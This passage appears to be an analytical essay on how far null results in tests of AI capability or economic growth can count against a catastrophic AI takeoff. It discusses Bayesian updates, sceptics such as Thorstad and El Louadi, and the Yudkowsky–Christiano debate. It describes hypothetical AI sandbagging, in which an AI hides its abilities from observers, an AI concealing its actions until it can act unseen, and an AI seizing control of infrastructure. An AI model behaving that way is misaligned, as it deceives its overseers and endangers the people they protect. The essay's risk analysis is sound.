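A measure can stay almost on trend after the growth that matters has begun. The LessWrong post *A slow takeoff might still look fast* describes a hypothetical economy in which AI drives one part and everything else drives the rest. The AI part grows faster but is too small to matter until just before it transforms the economy.

Suppose AI starts with 0.1% of world output and its output quadruples every year, while the rest grows by 3%. Total output grows by 3.3% in the first year, 7% in the third, 58% in the fifth and 142% in the sixth. In the first year or two, a test on world output would show almost no acceleration. A test on AI output would show steady exponential growth in all six years, even though the economy more than doubles in the sixth.

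An AI system might also have a reason to do badly on tests. Eliezer Yudkowsky has sketched a scenario in which an AI realizes that people are watching it and that it needs to hide its abilities. Its measured scores could then stay on trend while its real abilities rose. This objection is more speculative than the one about the economy, and the premise can fail without it.

### What finite data can settle

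A test on a short, noisy series can easily miss a large acceleration. But Ord shows that even perfect data would leave the long-run outcome open unless we make strong assumptions about the form of the growth equation. Whether capability reaches infinity at a finite date depends on how the speed of progress changes across all levels of capability, including those no AI has reached.

Suppose capability *A* grows at rate *A* until it reaches 1,000, and at rate *A*²/1,000 after that. Starting from 1, capability grows exponentially for 6.9 units of time and then becomes infinite one unit later. An analyst with exact data from the first 6.9 units would correctly conclude that growth had been exponential, but the data would show no sign of the later change.

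It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and conclude that growth will stay hyperbolic because the early data lie exactly on a hyperbola. Growth can still settle into a fast exponential, for example when the generation time reaches its minimum.

Ord still treats measurements over a finite range as limited evidence. If the speed of progress rises by more than 1% when capability rises by 1%, that counts in favour of an explosion, and a rise of less than 1% counts against one. He also recommends looking at how this relationship has been changing, and at how far and how quickly the generation time can fall. When the rise in speed is close to 1%, small measurement errors can reverse the forecast.

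This conclusion is easy to overuse. Any extrapolation could fail just beyond the last observation, so a forecaster needs a reason to expect a change there, such as the approach of full automation, and not just the possibility of one. Ord's result is also about growth to infinity, which a catastrophe doesn't require. Data can answer a finite question, such as whether capability will rise a hundredfold next year, although the answer may come too late to be useful.

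### Explosive growth without catastrophe

Super-exponential growth is neither necessary nor sufficient for a catastrophe. An AI's time horizon could become infinite just because the AI stopped making mistakes on a narrow range of tasks. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) sets out a chain of steps to a fast catastrophe, and superintelligence is only the first. The AI would also have to know how to cause a catastrophe, or find out quickly. It would then have to use that knowledge to gain control over something important, such as infrastructure, and misuse that control soon afterwards.

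Luuk's simulation suggests that finding out could be slow. An agent searches for useful hypotheses among useless ones. With probability β it picks the best one available, and otherwise it picks at random. If a fraction *r* of the hypotheses are useful, the chance of picking a useful one is

β + (1 − β)*r*

If half the hypotheses are useful, a highly intelligent agent with β = 0.9 succeeds 95% of the time and an ordinary one with β = 0.1 succeeds 55% of the time, so the better agent is only 1.7 times as fast. If one in a hundred is useful, it is 8.3 times as fast. The advantage can never exceed a factor of nine, the ratio of the two values of β.

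Each test takes the same time no matter which agent runs it. Even an agent that always chose perfectly needed 902 units of time when tests were slow, as in physical experiments, and 9.4 units when tests were a hundred times faster. Requiring outside approval for some steps cut the intelligent agent's advantage in the digital case from 8.6 to 2.8.

The limit of nine follows from how the model defines intelligence. A more capable AI might invent tests that need fewer resources, run many at once or think of hypotheses the ordinary agent never considers. Luuk says the simulation is not an empirical model of deployed systems and accepts that purely digital attacks could escalate quickly. His framework gives another reason to reject the first premise of the argument for safety, because an AI with enough control can do great harm without much intelligence.

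### How far a null result should move a belief

A null result can be evidence against a catastrophic takeoff, but it can't rule one out. The strength of that evidence depends on how often the test would give a null result even if a takeoff were coming.

Suppose someone assigns a 30% probability to a catastrophic takeoff. The test has a 0.8 probability of giving a null result if a takeoff is coming and 0.95 if it is not. In 1,000 imaginary worlds, 300 are heading for a takeoff. The test gives a null result in 240 of those and in 665 of the other 700. After a null result, the probability of a takeoff is therefore 240 out of 905, or 26.5%. The table repeats the calculation for other tests.

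| Chance of a null result if a takeoff is coming | Belief after a null result |
|---|---|
| 0.95 | 30% |
| 0.8 | 26.5% |
| 0.5 | 18% |
| 0.2 | 8% |

The 0.8 can result from reasonable doubts about the four assumptions, not only from a poor test. Suppose there is a 70% chance that the coming takeoff involves super-exponential growth, a 50% chance that such growth has already begun, a 70% chance that the measure records it, and a 60% chance that the test then detects it. Multiplying these gives about a 15% chance of a true detection. With a 5% chance of a false alarm in the remaining cases, the probability of a null result is about 0.81.

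Better statistics alone would not help much, because even if the test always detected super-exponential growth in the measure, a null result would lower the belief only to about 24%. In 65% of the worlds heading for a takeoff, super-exponential growth either never happens or has not begun, so every accurate test gives the same result as in a world with no takeoff. Repeated null results on other measures therefore can't lower the belief below about 22% unless the analyst also learns something about those two assumptions. For a single null result to lower it to 8%, each of the four assumptions would need a probability of about 94%.

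A positive result from the original test would raise the belief from 30% to 63%. That figure is too high if ordinary causes, such as a new training method, can also produce acceleration. If they would produce a positive result 15% of the time instead of 5%, the belief rises only to about 44%. This matters in late 2026 because the latest laboratory data suggest a speed-up, and researchers disagree about how much of it AI caused.

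### The sceptics' case

Thorstad's case is mostly about how likely an intelligence explosion is before anyone looks at a particular test. He argues against the hypothesis that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person. In one well-known model, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has risen a thousandfold after 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. Thorstad argues that sustained growth of this kind is so unusual that predicting it requires very strong evidence, not just an argument that it is possible.

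Thorstad gives substantial evidence that research gets harder. The number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, fell from over forty in the 1950s to less than one in the 2000s. Between 1971 and 2014, research on computer chips became 18 times less productive, and chips kept improving only because the industry put far more money and labour into them. Thorstad thinks AIs doing research would face the same decline, since it comes from the problems rather than the people working on them. He also acknowledges that some models of explosive growth already include this effect.

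He also argues that exponential growth in computing power has brought at best linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction. But the gains in chess and Go are measured in Elo ratings, which are logarithmic.

Thorstad is most persuasive about the limits of evidence from a short period. The philosopher David Chalmers had argued that small differences in design ability produce large differences in the machines designed, citing Alan Turing, who designed a computer when an average person would have designed nothing important. Thorstad replies that a single observation from the early days of computing can't show that growth will stay fast through many rounds of self-improvement. The same objection applies to null results, since a few years of steady growth can't show that growth will stay steady.

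A sceptic who accepts Thorstad's arguments might initially give catastrophic takeoff a 5% probability instead of 30%. A null result from the weaker test in the example would then lower that to 4.2%, and one from the more sensitive test would lower it to about 1%. With the weaker test, nearly all of the sceptic's confidence that there will be no catastrophic takeoff comes from Thorstad's general arguments rather than the null result.

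His critics mostly defend a more modest hypothesis. In *Rebooting the singularity*, Kirk-Giannini and Davidson (2025) argue that a weak version of the singularity hypothesis is much easier to defend than a strong one and almost as worrying for safety. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* considers the most extreme takeoffs highly improbable, but finds it credible that AI improving AI could quickly change capabilities enough to matter for safety. Evidence against sustained hyperbolic growth does little to rule out such a change.

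El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, argues more directly from the historical record. No intelligence explosion had happened in the sixty years since Good described one, and El Louadi concludes that people should become more sceptical of a near-term catastrophe. This reasoning is sound in principle, but the update should be small. Good's explosion begins only when a machine can design machines better than people can. If no such machine existed before 2025, we would expect no explosion by then, whether or not Good was right. The lack of an explosion does count against Good's timing, since he thought it more likely than not that people would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century.

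El Louadi also presents a chart in which loss falls smoothly from 2012 to 2025 with no sign of acceleration. But El Louadi calculated that line from the growth in training compute, using a standard scaling law, rather than from measured losses, so it could not have shown a speed-up caused by better algorithms. A second chart sets rising research spending against gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. The gains fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025, but scores on the test can't exceed 100%, so gains had to shrink as models approached that limit.

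His better argument is that if AI were taking over its own development, each improvement should need less human effort and computing power, yet companies were spending more and more. That was reasonable evidence that strong feedback had not begun by 2025, but much weaker evidence that it would not begin later.

### Sudden and gradual takeoff

A null result counts more heavily against some kinds of takeoff than others. Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated what the world would look like shortly before AI became overwhelmingly powerful. Christiano expects somewhat weaker AI to have transformed the economy by then. He defines a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Even this "slow" takeoff would be very fast, since doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year.

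Yudkowsky expects the economy to grow at about 5% a year until AI suddenly kills everyone. He thinks regulation and slow adoption will keep earlier systems from changing the economy much, and that research prototypes will be far ahead of commercial products. He also expects AI behavior to change at capability thresholds. For example, an AI that can hide 95% of what it is doing has a reason to wait until it can hide everything before acting.

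| | Yudkowsky's sudden takeoff | Christiano's gradual takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| World output beforehand | stays on trend | doubles in four years before it doubles in one |
| Slightly weaker AI | has little effect on the world | has a very large effect |
| AI that is mediocre at improving itself | may come only a month or an hour before AI that is great at it | comes early enough to change the world first |
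| Steady growth in output | expected until the end | evidence that takeoff is not close |

Christiano's view has some historical support. AI Impacts looked for times when world output doubled without first having doubled over a period four times as long. It found one between 4000 and 3000 BC and probably another between 10,000 and 4000 BC, but none since. Estimates for such early dates are very unreliable, though, and no earlier technology could do research on its own.

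Yudkowsky's main precedent is the evolution of humans. Chimpanzees have most of what makes a human brain work, but nothing close to a tenth of humanity's effect on the world. Christiano replies that evolution did not select for usefulness, whereas AI developers are trying to build useful systems and will therefore find the intermediate steps. Yudkowsky considers this a guess about how AI will develop, not a good reason to expect smooth progress.

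He also compares self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction, where a tiny change in the multiplication factor separates a reaction that dies out from one that explodes. If each generation of neutrons is 0.999 times as large as the last, the reaction shrinks to about 1/22,000 of its original size after 10,000 generations. If each is 1.001 times as large, it grows about 22,000-fold.

The comparison also suggests that the pace of AI progress might give a warning before the factor reaches 1. If an outside source keeps supplying neutrons, their number levels off at 10 times the supply when the factor is 0.9, at 100 times when it is 0.99 and at 1,000 times when it is 0.999. Physicists can therefore tell when a reactor is approaching the threshold. In AI research, people are the outside source. If each advance leads AI to contribute another half as large, which leads to another half as large as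 that, and so on, the factor is 0.5 and progress runs at twice the human pace. At a factor of 0.9, it runs at ten times the human pace. Anyone measuring the pace would get a warning unless the factor jumped from well below 1 to above it in a single step, such as the release of one new model.

A test on world output would give no such warning of Yudkowsky's takeoff. Suppose someone assigns a 15% chance to a sudden takeoff and a 15% chance to a gradual one. They think the test has a 30% chance of finding steady growth if a gradual takeoff is coming, and a 95% chance if a sudden takeoff or none is coming. After finding steady growth, they should lower the chance of a gradual takeoff to about 5% and raise that of a sudden one to about 17%. The chance of either takeoff falls from 30% to 22%, but if one comes, it is now about three times as likely to be sudden as gradual.
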